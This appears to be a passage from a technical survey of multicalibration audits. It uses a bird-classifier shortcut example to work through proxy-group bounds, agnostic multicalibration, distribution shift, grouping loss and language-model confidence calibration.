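The data did not cause this. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) distinguish the size of a miscalibration from the strength of the evidence for it. They measure the evidence by dividing the error by the variation that chance would produce if the predictions were right. The table shows this ratio for the shortcut model with 2,000 audit photographs, for groups fixed in advance.

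| Group | Members | Average error per member | Violation (absolute value) | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs over water | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All landbirds | 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.0475 | 14 |
| Photographs over water that the crude detector reads as landbirds | 230 | 0.124 | 0.01425 | 9 |
| Landbirds over water | 50 | 0.95 | 0.02375 | 31 |

All four groups pass at a tolerance of 0.05. The last has the strongest evidence of an error but only half the violation of the second. An audit should therefore report each group's average error, its size and the strength of the evidence for that error, as well as whether the violation is under a threshold.

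Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure errors relative to the group for a related reason. If the tolerance applied to the population average, a model could spread its predictions over many distinct values, each covering very few people, and pass at every value even if its predictions were badly wrong. They note that a relative error of α in a group that makes up a share γ of the population requires estimates accurate to αγ. For α = 0.05 and γ = 0.025 this is 0.00125, 40 times stricter than a population tolerance of 0.05.

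The correction algorithm has the same limitation. Futami and Ishida's version makes a correction only when an estimated violation exceeds three quarters of the tolerance, which is 0.0375 at ε = 0.05. If the class contained only the two halves of the failure group, the algorithm would return the shortcut model unchanged.

### Experiments with groups from metadata

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset in advance, from features or metadata such as race, age or the words in a comment. They mainly measured the worst group's calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between the predicted probability and the outcome frequency.

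Small neural networks gained almost nothing on four of the five tabular datasets because they were already well calibrated in every group. On the image and text tasks, where the models were larger and had more to gain, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The largest drop, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a vision transformer on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides. Hansen and colleagues also tried *isotonic regression*, which adjusts the scores with a single increasing curve and ignores groups. The next table compares the two methods on toxic comments and product reviews.

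| Model and data | Worst-group error, original | After multicalibration | After isotonic regression | Accuracy (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT on CivilComments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 91.5%, 91.5%, 91.6% |
| ResNet-56 on Amazon Polarity | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 86.7%, 84.8%, 86.3% |

On CivilComments, the simpler method, isotonic regression, did better. It treats every group alike, so much of the worst-group error there must have been a general error in the scores, and the result is weak evidence about shortcuts. Isotonic regression would not change the shortcut model, because its scores of 0.95 and 0.05 are already right on average.

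A group such as "comments that mention Muslims" is defined by the shortcut alone, like the group of photographs taken over water. A toxicity model can be calibrated on this group and still be wrong about the harmless comments in it.

Hansen and colleagues found that the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings. Many settings did not improve on the original model, and a full search could take several hours. They recommend trying a standard calibration method first and checking whether the worst group's error is already acceptable.

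Futami and Ishida followed a similar design in 2026, with a finite list of groups chosen beforehand, but assumed that complete labels were unavailable. Suppose the audit has a sample of confirmed waterbirds, a sample of unlabelled photographs and the overall share π of waterbirds. The violation of an auditor g can then be computed as

π · E[g(X) | Y = 1] − E[g(X) · p(X)].

We can compute the first average from the waterbirds alone and the second from the unlabelled photographs. For the crude detector, 19% of waterbirds are over water and misread as landbirds, so the first term is 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095. The detector marks 11.5% of all photographs, each with a prediction of 0.95, so the second term is 0.109. The violation is −0.014, the same as with full labels. This could save an audit many labels, but the unlabelled sample must still contain landbirds over water, and π must be accurate.

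They tested corrections based on such incomplete labels with a vision transformer on CelebA and a BERT model on CivilComments. Both ordinary calibration and multicalibration improved, with no large loss of accuracy. *Platt scaling*, which fits a two-parameter curve to the scores, was again a strong competitor, performing about as well as the multicalibration algorithm in several CelebA settings. Like those of Hansen and colleagues, these experiments measure errors on groups that someone had already listed.

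### Experiments with learned groups

Modenesi and colleagues learn the groups, which they call pockets, from the outcomes. On one sample, they train a random forest to predict the outcome from the features. They treat two cases as similar if many of the forest's trees send them to the same final branch, and they group similar cases into pockets. They then fix the pockets and measure the audited model's average error in each on a separate sample. They form the pockets without using the demographic attribute or the audited model's errors. A second set of pockets, based on a linear model, is meant to catch errors that follow one strong predictor.

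The approach found errors that overall checks miss. APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, predicted more than twice the observed mortality in a low-risk pocket containing half of the stays that had a prediction. Two chest X-ray classifiers had no detectable overall error after recalibration but had errors in opposite directions in different pockets.

Shortcut failures are a harder case for this method. In the two-feature example, a forest that can use the bird gains no accuracy by also splitting on the background, because the bird already determines the outcome. The pockets would be roughly waterbirds and landbirds, each with an average error of 9.5 points. The audit would detect this average error but would not isolate the 5% of each pocket where the error is 95 points. Modenesi and colleagues report a similar weakness in their audit, which did worse than a grouping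 based on the model's own errors when the error was on a feature unrelated to the outcome.

Their rule for when a pocket has enough data may also exclude confident errors, because it requires the most data where the model is most confident. To protect against false alarms, it requires at least 100 cases and, according to the model's predictions, at least 10 expected outcomes of each kind. Among landbirds over water, the shortcut model predicts only 5% landbirds, so the rule needs 200 of them to expect 10. At the original mix, the group remains "untested" until the audit sample reaches 8,000.

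Tax and colleagues at Meta also avoid listing groups. Their method needs only a list of features, such as age and country. Boosted decision trees find the groups from these features and the model's score. Training stops when the loss on held-out data stops improving, and the method returns the original model if the first round does not help. Meta reports that the corrected models beat Platt scaling in 24 of 27 live tests, and that log loss improved for 88.7% of more than 120 models. These figures measure overall performance, so the improvements could come from groups unrelated to shortcuts.

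The method also forbids any branch where the sum of p(1 − p) over its cases falls below a limit, with p being the current prediction. Fifty cases with a prediction of 0.5 total 12.5, while 50 landbirds over water with a prediction of 0.95 total only 2.4. Anyone using either method to look for shortcut failures should lower these limits for the suspected group and check any finding on fresh data.

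### Wording a result of no violation

An audit can almost never justify the conclusion that a model is multicalibrated, because that would mean no auditor in the class has a violation. A search that finds no violation supports a narrower statement. Modenesi and colleagues set a good example by reporting which pockets have a detectable error, what size of error the confidence interval rules out in the others, and which pockets had too few cases to test.

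For the bird photographs, a report could read: "We audited 2,000 held-out photographs from the training population, of which 98 had a background that did not match the bird. Depth-two trees that took the last layer as input found no group of 100 or more photographs with an average error above 10 points. We did not test smaller groups. The search found 7 of the 10 errors that we planted." A reader can see that the group of landbirds over water, with about 50 photographs, was too small to test, and that the search misses some errors even in larger groups.

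If the audit data contained no birds on unusual backgrounds, the first sentence of the report should state this and explain that the audit therefore did not test whether the model relies on the background.

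## Bounding the error on a group the auditors cannot compute

Auditors can report an average error only for groups they can mark. Suppose they have the background of each photograph but nothing that identifies the bird, so they cannot mark the landbirds over water. They can still measure the model's error on a *proxy group*, a computable stand-in for the true group. How much they can infer about the error on landbirds over water depends on how often a photograph belongs to one group but not the other.

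### The proxy bound

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, limit how far the two errors can differ. In their setting, a proxy developer has inputs with true group membership but no outcomes, while the auditor has inputs with outcomes but no membership, for instance because privacy rules keep patients' race out of the records. The developer gives the auditor a proxy that uses only the input, along with its *misclassification rate*, the share of all cases in which the proxy and the true membership differ. They look for an upper limit because earlier research, which they cite, found that proxies usually can't determine exactly how a model's error rates differ between groups.

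Write g for the true group and ĝ for the proxy (1 for members, 0 for everyone else), err for the misclassification rate, and MSE for the model's mean squared error, which is the same as its average squared loss. Then

|E[ g · (Y − p) ]| ≤ |E[ ĝ · (Y − p) ]| + min( err, √(err · MSE) ).

The proof is short.

1. Since g = ĝ + (g − ĝ), the violation of g is the violation of ĝ plus a remainder, E[ (g − ĝ) · (Y − p) ].
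2. The difference g − ĝ is 0 wherever the proxy is right and 1 or −1 wherever it is wrong, so only misclassified cases contribute to the remainder.
3. Outcome and prediction never differ by more than 1, so the remainder is at most err in size.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of g − ĝ is err and that of Y − p is MSE, so the remainder is also at most √(err · MSE).

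The square root is the smaller limit when the model's squared error is below the misclassification rate. In that case the model is too accurate overall to be badly wrong on every case that the proxy misclassifies. Bharti and colleagues prove the same bound for multicalibration. They measure the violation separately at each predicted value and average the sizes. For several groups, they take the largest limit.

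The earlier split of the error into visible and hidden parts is exact, but computing the hidden part requires knowing both group membership and outcome for the same cases. The proxy bound avoids this requirement by assuming the worst possible error on every case the proxy misclassifies.

### What the bound allows the shortcut model

If the auditors have only S, their most accurate proxy for landbirds over water marks no photographs. It is wrong on 2.5% of all cases, while a proxy that marked every photograph over water would be wrong on 47.5%. The violation on an empty group is 0, so the bound is the smaller of err, which is 0.025, and the square root of err times the shortcut model's MSE. The MSE is 0.0475, so the square root is 0.034 and the bound is 0.025. The true error is 0.02375.

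The bound is nearly tight but uninformative. The group makes up 2.5% of cases, so a bound of 0.025 allows an average error of 1.0 per member, the largest possible. A model that recognised every bird would get the same bound from this proxy. A proxy that assigns no cases to the group has a misclassification rate equal to the group's share of cases. A proxy can therefore give an informative bound only if its misclassification rate, or the model's MSE, is smaller than that share.

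Suppose a developer corrects the model until its error on the proxy is zero and wants to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 per group member. The group is 2.5% of the population, so this is 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 in population terms, and the proxy may misclassify at most 0.25% of all cases, a tenth of the group's size. The square root relaxes this limit only if the corrected model's MSE is below 0.0025, about a twentieth of the shortcut model's. If the proxy combines the background with a reading of the bird, the reading must be right for at least 99.5% of the photographs over water. If it is right for less than 95%, the shortcut's own accuracy, the proxy misclassifies more cases than one that marks nobody.

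The following table applies the bound to the ways of reading the bird from earlier sections.

| Proxy for landbirds over water | Share of all cases misclassified | Violation on the proxy (size) | Error per member still possible after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nobody | 2.5% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Crude detector, right 80% of the time | 10% | 0.014 | 2.8 |
| Probe, right 92.9% of the time | 3.6% | 0.020 | 1.4 |
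| Generative classifier's labels | 1.6% | 0.018 | 0.64 |
| Reading that is right 99.5% of the time | 0.25% | 0.024 | 0.1 |

Any figure of 1 or more in the last column rules nothing out. The crude detector and the probe both find the shortcut model's error easily, but neither can certify a corrected model. A proxy can find an error just by marking a group in which failures are more common than usual, but it has to make almost no mistakes to bound one.

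The bound is also much looser for the crude detector than for the empty proxy. Waterbirds over water make up 95% of the detector's mistakes, and the model is off by only 0.05 on them, but the bound allows for a large error on each. The two violations differ by 0.0095, while the bound on that difference is 0.069.

### Measuring the misclassification rate

To use the bound, an auditor needs the proxy's misclassification rate. Estimating it requires a random sample of cases from the audited population, with each case's true group membership known. If the proxy makes no mistakes on 1,200 such cases, the rate is below 0.25% with 95% confidence.

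Those 1,200 photographs would include about 30 landbirds over water. If their labels are available too, the auditor can average the model's error on them without a proxy. That error would be large, because the shortcut model gives each of the 30 a 95% chance of being a waterbird. The bound is useful mainly when nobody can link group membership to outcomes. This is common with patient records but unusual with photographs, since anyone who can say which bird is in the picture has also supplied the label. It could happen with chest drains if one team had marked the drains and the visible signs of a collapsed lung, and another team held the confirmed diagnoses.

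### Experiments on census data and X-rays

To test the bound, Bharti and colleagues took datasets that record race and sex, hid one or both from the models, and trained proxies to infer group membership from the remaining features. They then used the recorded attributes to confirm that the errors on the true groups were below the bounds.

Two of the tasks use 2018 census survey data from California, with about 200,000 people. One is to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year, with race hidden. The proxy for white women misclassified 12.2% of people, the proxy for multiracial people 4.7% and the proxy for Black women 2.7%. The other task is to predict whether a low-income person has public health insurance, with sex hidden. The data include whether a person gave birth in the past year, which helps to infer sex, and the proxy for women misclassified 7.9% of people.

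The third task is to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in 127,118 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The researchers hid race and sex and used a neural network to infer them from the images. The proxy for women misclassified 2.7% of cases, the one for white patients 9.2% and the one for Black women 2.0%.

| Task | Model | Bound before adjustment | Bound after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
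| Income | Decision tree | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public insurance | Decision tree | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Pleural effusion | Decision tree on features from a pretrained network | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Pleural effusion | Linear model on the same features | 0.11 | Almost unchanged |
| Pleural effusion | Network trained on the X-rays | 0.12 | Almost unchanged |

The adjustment is a multicalibration algorithm that treats the proxies as the groups. It can lower the MSE and the violation on the proxies, but it can't change the proxies' misclassification rates. It helped the decision trees, which were badly calibrated on some proxies. The last two models in the table already had a violation of only about 0.03 on the proxies, so most of their bound comes from the proxies' mistakes, and only a better proxy could reduce that part.

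Each figure in the table is the largest limit over all the groups. A limit of 0.12 rules out nothing for a group that makes up 12% of patients or less, so it is better to compute a small group's limit separately. For Black women in the X-ray data, that limit is at most 0.020 plus the violation on their proxy.

These experiments are a favourable case because the hidden attributes leave clear traces in the input. A network can infer sex from a chest X-ray much more accurately than the crude detector recognises birds. Proxies for a shortcut's failure group could be equally good if they take the photograph as input. If they take only a representation that holds nothing but S, the best proxy is still the empty group.

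### When no predictor can satisfy every group

If the auditors obtain true membership separately from the input, they no longer need a proxy, but there may be no model that passes the audit. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, point out that multicalibration normally assumes a model can vary its predictions freely between groups. This is reasonable when membership depends on the input, but it fails when the model cannot see membership or may not use it, as with a protected attribute. They call the version for this situation *agnostic multicalibration*.

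In their example, a predictor sees an input but not which of two groups the case belongs to, so it has to give both groups the same prediction for the same input. On a randomly chosen half of the possible inputs, members of group 1 always have outcome 0 and members of group 2 always have outcome 1. On the other half, the outcome is a coin toss in both groups. If the predictor outputs 0.5 everywhere, its predictions on the first half are 0.5 too high for group 1 and 0.5 too low for group 2. If the groups are equally common, each has a violation of 0.125. Lowering a prediction reduces group 1's violation by exactly as much as it increases group 2's, so no predictor can get both below 0.125.

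Because multicalibration checks each range of predicted values separately, a predictor can make these violations look smaller without improving. With three ranges of equal width, for example, it could move its predictions for a quarter of the disputed inputs to just below one third, and for another quarter to just above two thirds. This spreads the errors over three ranges and lowers the worst violation in any range to 0.0625, although the predictions are slightly worse. To do this, the predictor would have to learn which inputs are disputed, which takes a number of samples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

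Haghtalab and colleagues therefore chose a standard that doesn't reward this. Their baseline is the smallest worst-group violation that any predictor on the input could achieve without splitting predictions into ranges. A model meets the standard if its violation in each range exceeds the baseline by no more than the tolerance and it gives the same prediction to inputs with the same probabilities of group membership. When a single predictor is right for every group, the baseline is zero and the standard reduces to ordinary multicalibration.

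A shortcut's failure group fits this setting well. Suppose the model's input is a representation that contains only S, and someone supplies the bird's type separately for the audit cases. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. Any predictor gives all photographs over water the same prediction a, so the violation is 0.025·a for landbirds over water and 0.475·(1 − a) for waterbirds over water. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at a = 0.95, where both are 0.02375. The same holds over land by symmetry.

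The shortcut model already outputs 0.95 over water. Its violations equal the baseline, so it meets the agnostic standard with a tolerance of zero, even though it is wrong by 0.95 on every landbird over water. As the standard implies, no model using only S could do better for all four groups, but that does not help someone relying on the model.

The baseline also depends on which groups the designer lists. If landbirds over water were the only group, a predictor that output 0 for everything over water would have no violation, so the baseline would be zero. The shortcut model would then fail by comparison with a predictor that is wrong about every waterbird over water. The designer should therefore list all the groups that share an input.

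Comparing baselines for different inputs is more useful. The baseline is zero for the photograph, because the bird is visible and a single predictor can be right for all four groups. It is 0.02375 for the representation, so the conflict between the groups comes from information the network discarded.

### When membership can only be inferred

Sometimes nobody can determine whether an example belongs to a group, but its features make membership more or less likely. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, study populations made up of several subpopulations, each with its own distribution of features. The simplest example is two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points, so a point between them could have come from either.

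They define a group's error in two ways. The *discriminant error* counts each case only towards its most likely group. The *likelihood error* counts each case towards every group, weighted by the probability that it belongs there, much as the lending estimate weighted each applicant by the probability of belonging to a racial group.

A natural method is to learn the clusters and then calibrate the predictions within each one. Dai and colleagues show that this method's total error after T predictions grows like T^(2/3), and that it needs the clusters to be well separated. Their own method uses the early cases to build a finite list of membership functions that comes close to every plausible clustering, then applies a multicalibration algorithm to the whole list, without choosing one clustering. Its total error grows only like √T, however much the clusters overlap. For a million predictions,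 ignoring constants, this is 1,000 instead of 10,000, so calibrating predictions for a group can take less data than learning who belongs to it.

The guarantee assumes that, among cases with the same features, the outcome doesn't depend on the group. Under this assumption there is no hidden error, so the likelihood error in a group equals its true error. A representation that contains only S violates the assumption, because the outcome still depends on the bird.

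Both measures then miss the failure. Each photograph over water has a 5% chance of showing a landbird, so its most likely group is the waterbirds. The discriminant error therefore assigns no photographs to landbirds over water and is zero. The likelihood error weights every photograph over water by 0.05, and the model's average error over water is zero, so the likelihood error is also zero.

Adding the crude bird detector to the features helps only a little. A photograph over water that the detector classifies as a landbird has a 17% chance of showing one, which is still too low to place it in that group under the discriminant error. The likelihood error comes to 9 points per member, but the true figure is 95. The assumption still fails because the outcome depends on the actual bird, and the detector's output leaves some uncertainty about which kind it is.

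If the features are the whole photograph, the assumption holds because the visible bird determines the label. But the four combinations of bird and background would then have to form clusters of the assumed kind, which is unlikely for photographs themselves. The results for bell-shaped clusters might be a fair approximation for features from a pretrained network.

The group's small size is another obstacle. An error of 0.1 per landbird over water averages to only 0.0025 over all cases. With ten features, four groups and round clouds, the bound of Dai and colleagues falls to that level after about 13 million predictions, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough. An auditor can use either measure on a finished model, but the guarantee does not carry over because it applies to a learner that updates its predictions as outcomes arrive.

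## What a passed audit says about confident errors when the correlation breaks

The shortcut model passes any audit that uses the same representation on its own data, because its last layer is optimal for the background. It is right on 95% of those photographs. Suppose someone uses it in a region where waterbirds stand on land as often as on water, so that S and C agree in half of cases. The model still outputs 0.95 or 0.05 for every photograph, but it now gets half of them wrong.

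### Reweighting the audit data

The *density ratio* of a case is how much more common it is in the new population than in the audit data. Photographs with a matching background fall from 95% of cases to 50%, so their ratio is about 0.53. Mismatched photographs rise from 5% to 50%, so their ratio is 10. If each input has the same probability of the outcome in both populations, multiplying by the ratio w(X) turns an average over the audit data into an average over the new population:

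E_new[ Y − p(X) ] = E_audit[ w(X) · (Y − p(X)) ].

The right-hand side is the violation for an auditor with weight w. According to Wu and colleagues, Kim and others showed in 2022, in a separate paper from *Multiaccuracy*, that a multicalibrated model stays calibrated in the new population if the auditor class contains the density ratio. The equation also holds among the cases at each predicted value, so where the violation is zero, the prediction is right on average in the new population too.

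The separate check at each value is essential. Over all photographs, the auditor w has a violation of zero, because in the new population the model's predictions are 45 points too high over water and 45 points too low over land. Among the photographs with a prediction of 0.95, the violation is

0.025 × 10 × (−0.95) + 0.475 × 0.526 × 0.05 = −0.225.

These photographs are half of all cases, so the average error is 45 points. An audit with this auditor would therefore have predicted the failure from the original data alone.

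The tolerance weakens the guarantee considerably. Auditors have weights between −1 and 1, so the designer has to divide w by 10, which shrinks the violation to −0.0225. The model then passes at a tolerance of 0.05. In general, a tolerance of α on the scaled auditor allows an error of up to 10α in the new population. At α = 0.05 the limit is 0.5, so the model can pass while being completely wrong on every photograph over water. The proxy bound grows in the same way, because landbirds over water go from 2.5% of cases to 25%.

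The estimate also depends heavily on a few photographs. With these weights, 2,000 audit photographs have an effective sample size of about 380 by the usual formula. If the audit data contain no mismatched photographs, reweighting cannot make the data represent the new population.

A designer rarely knows in advance how far the correlation will fall. If S and C agree in a fraction λ of new cases, the ratio is λ/0.95 for matching photographs and (1 − λ)/0.05 for the others. For every λ, the ratio is a weighted sum of two auditors, one that marks every photograph and one that marks the failure group. A model with zero violation for both auditors at every score is therefore calibrated for any λ, even if the correlation reverses completely.

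In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) also name better accuracy under reweighting as a benefit of multicalibration. Their metric is the largest miscalibration among a list of subpopulations, after scaling each one by how precisely the data can measure it. For the shortcut model with 2,000 photographs, it would be about 0.15 if the list included landbirds over water, but about 0.01, which is noise, if the list separated photographs by background alone. Guy and colleagues also generate subpopulations automatically by splitting the cases at random on recorded features, which helps only if those features include something about the bird.

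### The same shift with and without the bird

No function of S alone equals the density ratio. In both populations, half of the photographs are over water, so the ratio of the background's frequencies is 1. Monitoring the model's scores after deployment would not reveal the shift, since half of them would still be 0.95 and half 0.05.

Wu and colleagues distinguish *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the outcome's relation to the input does not, from *concept shift*, where that relation also changes. If the auditors use both S and C, the change in the birds' surroundings is a covariate shift, because the label equals C before and after. It is a concept shift if they use only S, because the probability that a photograph with a water background shows a waterbird falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The 2022 result therefore applies to auditors that can recognise the bird, but not to auditors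 whose representation holds only S.

A same-representation audit covers some shifts. Suppose 80% of the new photographs are over water, but 95% of those still show waterbirds and 95% of the photographs over land still show landbirds. The ratio is 1.6 over water and 0.4 over land, so it depends only on S, and the model's predictions stay right on average.

For covariate shift, Wu and colleagues prove a stronger result about squared loss. If the class is rich enough and contains the product of each auditor with any of the density ratios, a sufficiently well multicalibrated model has squared loss within 3γ of the lowest possible in every new population. However, for a model with m distinct predictions, the average squared violation must be at most γ⁶/(256m²). With two predictions and γ = 0.1, that is about one billionth, and the guarantee still allows an excess loss of 0.3. The theorem is more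 useful as evidence that multicalibration and shift are connected than as a standard for testing a model.

### Auditors that depend on the outcome

An auditor that cannot recognise the bird can still use its label if the audit data include labels. Wu and colleagues let the weight depend on both the input and the outcome, so the density ratio in the example becomes 10 where the background does not match the label and 0.53 where it does.

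They prove that if the class contains the ratios for a set of populations, relabelling the model's scores can lower its squared loss by at most 2√α in any of those populations, where α is now the largest average squared violation. The shortcut model fails this audit by a wide margin. In the new population, changing both of its scores to 0.5 would lower its loss from 0.4525 to 0.25.

A model that uses only S can pass by outputting 0.5 for everything. That prediction is calibrated in both populations, but its squared loss on the original mix is 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for a calibrated prediction based on S. A model that recognises the bird passes with a loss of zero. So the extended audit penalises reliance on the shortcut, even where the shortcut makes predictions more accurate.

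This is close to a goal from research on robust learning called *invariance*. A representation is invariant across several *environments*, such as hospitals, if the same rule for turning it into a prediction is best in each of them. When invariance is exact, patients with the same representation have the same average outcome in every hospital. Wu and colleagues prove that invariance is equivalent, up to a loss of precision, to their extended multicalibration when the auditors are the density ratios of each environment relative to the pooled data. A model that passes with an average squared violation of α is invariant to within 2√α. Conversely, a model invariant to within α has an average squared violation of at most √(α/D), where D is the smallest environment's share of the data.

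Suppose the bird photographs come equally from two sites. S and C agree in 98% of cases at the first site and 92% at the second, which averages 95%. The shortcut model is calibrated on the pooled data, but its prediction of 0.95 over water is 3 points too low at the first site and 3 points too high at the second. An auditor can find these errors by grouping the photographs by site alone, without being able to recognise birds.

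These small differences determine the model's error in the new region. The mix in which S and C agree half the time equals 8 times the 92% site minus 7 times the 98% site, since 8 × 0.92 − 7 × 0.98 = 0.50. The model's error in the new region is the same weighted sum of its errors at the sites, 8 × (−0.03) − 7 × 0.03 = −0.45, which is the 45 points found above. But a tolerance of t at each site allows an error of 15t in the new region, so an audit can rule out a 10-point error only if it rules out gaps of about two thirds of a point at the sites. Estimating a gap that precisely would take around 4,300 photographs over water from each site.

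If S and C agreed in 95% of cases at both sites, the shortcut model would be invariant across them and would pass. The method therefore needs either environments in which the correlation differs or an assumption about how future populations will differ from the audit data. Wu and colleagues build such assumptions into the choice of density ratios, which a designer can take from recorded environments or base on the cases that are hard for a model. In the two-feature example, the shortcut model's hard cases are exactly the failure group. With noisy labels, the hard cases would also include mislabelled photographs, which no model can predict.

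Wu and colleagues report that a correction algorithm based on this theory did better than existing methods on data about poverty, personal income and power consumption. They also point out that choosing between models is difficult without validation data from the place where the model will be used. A passed audit across environments has the same limit, because it covers only populations that can be represented by combining the recorded environments.

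### Errors behind a single score

People often have only a confidence score to help them decide whether to rely on an answer. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study how much the true probabilities can vary among cases with the same calibrated score. In their example, a cancer-risk model gives a group of patients a probability of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. Half of those patients could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the other half to one in which only 20% do.

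The gap between a model's loss and the best possible loss has two parts. *Calibration loss* comes from scores that are wrong on average. *Grouping loss* comes from variation in the true probability among cases with the same score. For squared loss, grouping loss is the variance of the true probability at each score, averaged over the scores. If the two subgroups of patients are equal in size, the grouping loss is 0.16.

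Nobody sees the true probabilities, so nobody can measure grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive a lower bound that can be estimated:

1. Collect the cases with similar scores.
2. Divide them into regions according to their features.
3. Estimate the share of positive outcomes in each region.
4. Compute the variance of these shares, with a correction for sampling noise.

The explained part of the grouping loss is the variation between regions, and it leaves out variation within them. If half the cases with a score of 0.7 fall in a region where 60% are positive and half in one where 80% are, the explained part is 0.01.

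Step 1 introduces an error because sorting scores into bins puts cases with different scores together, which makes the true probabilities in a bin look more varied than they are at any one score. A perfect model whose scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 would appear to have a grouping loss of about 0.02 if all its cases went into one bin. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this extra variation.

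In the two-feature example, the grouping loss is the shortcut model's entire squared loss of 0.0475. The explained part is about 0.0046, roughly a tenth of the total, if the crude bird detector defines the regions, and zero if the regions depend only on S. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the grouping loss is small, since the regions may mix examples that have the same score but different label probabilities.

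In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, a preprint on language models, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a similar decomposition to work out what recalibration can repair. A *scalar recalibration* is any function that replaces one score with another. They prove that the squared loss after recalibration is the sum of outcome noise, information hidden by the original score, and mapping error, which is the average squared gap between the new score and the true outcome frequency among cases with the same original score. Recalibration can change only the mapping error.

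| Part of the shortcut model's squared loss | Original mix | S and C agree in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise, given the photograph | 0 | 0 |
| Information hidden by the score | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Mapping error | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Total | 0.0475 | 0.4525 |

Recalibrating with labels from the new region could remove 0.2025 of the error by changing both scores to 0.5. Removing the remaining 0.25 would require information about the bird. The second row would count as noise for auditors whose representation holds only S.

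Recalibration often also has to preserve the order of the scores, because users want a higher score to remain at least as good as a lower one. Dey and colleagues call the extra loss from this constraint the pooling gap. In their example, three equally common scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have true frequencies of 0, 1 and 0.5. The best recalibration that preserves the order gives the last two scores the same value, 0.75, which adds 1/24 to the loss.

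### Audits of language-model confidence

Dey and colleagues illustrate hidden information with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct and the other 20% are all wrong because they mix up minutes and hours. The score is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who recognises a unit-conversion question can predict every error. If the original confidence was 0.9, changing it to 0.8 lowers the squared loss from 0.17 to 0.16, but the score still doesn't separate the conversion questions from the rest. This is the same pattern as the birds, with the conversion questions as the failure group.

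They tested audits on simulated data with two scores, 0.35 and 0.65, and two equally common subgroups. In one subgroup, the true probability of a correct answer was higher than the score by a fixed amount, and in the other it was lower by the same amount, so the score stayed calibrated overall. The tests had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how often each test reported an error.

| Prompts in the audit | Hidden error in each subgroup | Test using score and subgroup | Test using score only |
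|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 5 points | 12.7% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 5 points | 44.5% | 5.4% |
| 2,000 | 5 points | 97.9% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 10 points | 97.4% | 4.6% |
| 2,000 | 35 points | 100% | 5.0% |

More data helped the test that could use the subgroup but not the test that used only the score, even when the error was 35 points. The score-only test was better at detecting a plain distortion of the scores, which it did in 67.7% of trials with 500 prompts, compared with 55.8% for the subgroup test. The simulation favours the subgroup test because the subgroups are large and the test observes membership directly. A shortcut's failure group is small, and an auditor usually has to infer who belongs to it.

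The model's *hidden states*, its internal vectors, might supply that information. Dey and colleagues had four small open models answer each question once from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Various predictors then estimated whether each answer was correct. On BoolQ, adding the hidden states to the model's probabilities for all the options clearly reduced the squared loss for two models, by 0.008 and 0.011. The results for the other two, and for all four models on ARC, were too uncertain to show a difference. The ARC predictors were fitted on easy questions and tested on harder ones, so the hidden states gave no clear gain under this population shift. ARC also had fewer questions for fitting and testing, which could explain part of this.

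Reducing a rich predictor to a single recalibrated score often erased its gains. The rich predictor used directly had a lower loss for all four models on BoolQ, by 0.012 to 0.017, and for one of the four on ARC. With a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction increased the loss on BoolQ but slightly lowered it on ARC.

Other experiments support using a model's internal information under shift. Dey and colleagues trained probes to predict correctness from a model's final answer state and related measures, then tested them on harder questions, new tasks or new subjects. In all six settings, using the probe directly gave a lower loss than any recalibrated score. Recalibrating the score with the probe's predictions on unlabelled questions from the new population also lowered the loss by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with recalibration on old labels. This recalibration relies on the probe being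 right on average at each score in the new population. A probe that uses only the background would output 0.95 over water in the new region and leave the mapping error at 0.2025.

One of their audits found a real group of confident errors that nobody had predicted. The researchers fitted decision trees to the errors on one sample and tested the resulting groups on another. One group contained 510 answers to 179 prompts, with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.01. The answers averaged 1,024 tokens, which was the length limit. The researchers inspected 20 of the long answers, and all had reached the limit without giving a final answer. A simple tree could find the problem because the auditors had access to answer length. Once they knew the cause, they could mark nearly the same group by flagging every answer of exactly 1,024 tokens.

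A test that finds no error is much weaker evidence. The same method reported no errors in 1,440 audit plans on another set of scores, with only 75 to 100 prompts per audit, but Dey and colleagues warn that this does not establish that the scores were sufficient. They instead give a formula for an upper limit on the error. If an auditor marks a single group and the average measured error is exactly zero on 2,000 independent cases, the formula still allows a violation of up to 0.077 with 95% confidence. Ruling out a violation as small as the one on landbirds over water would take about 21,000 cases.

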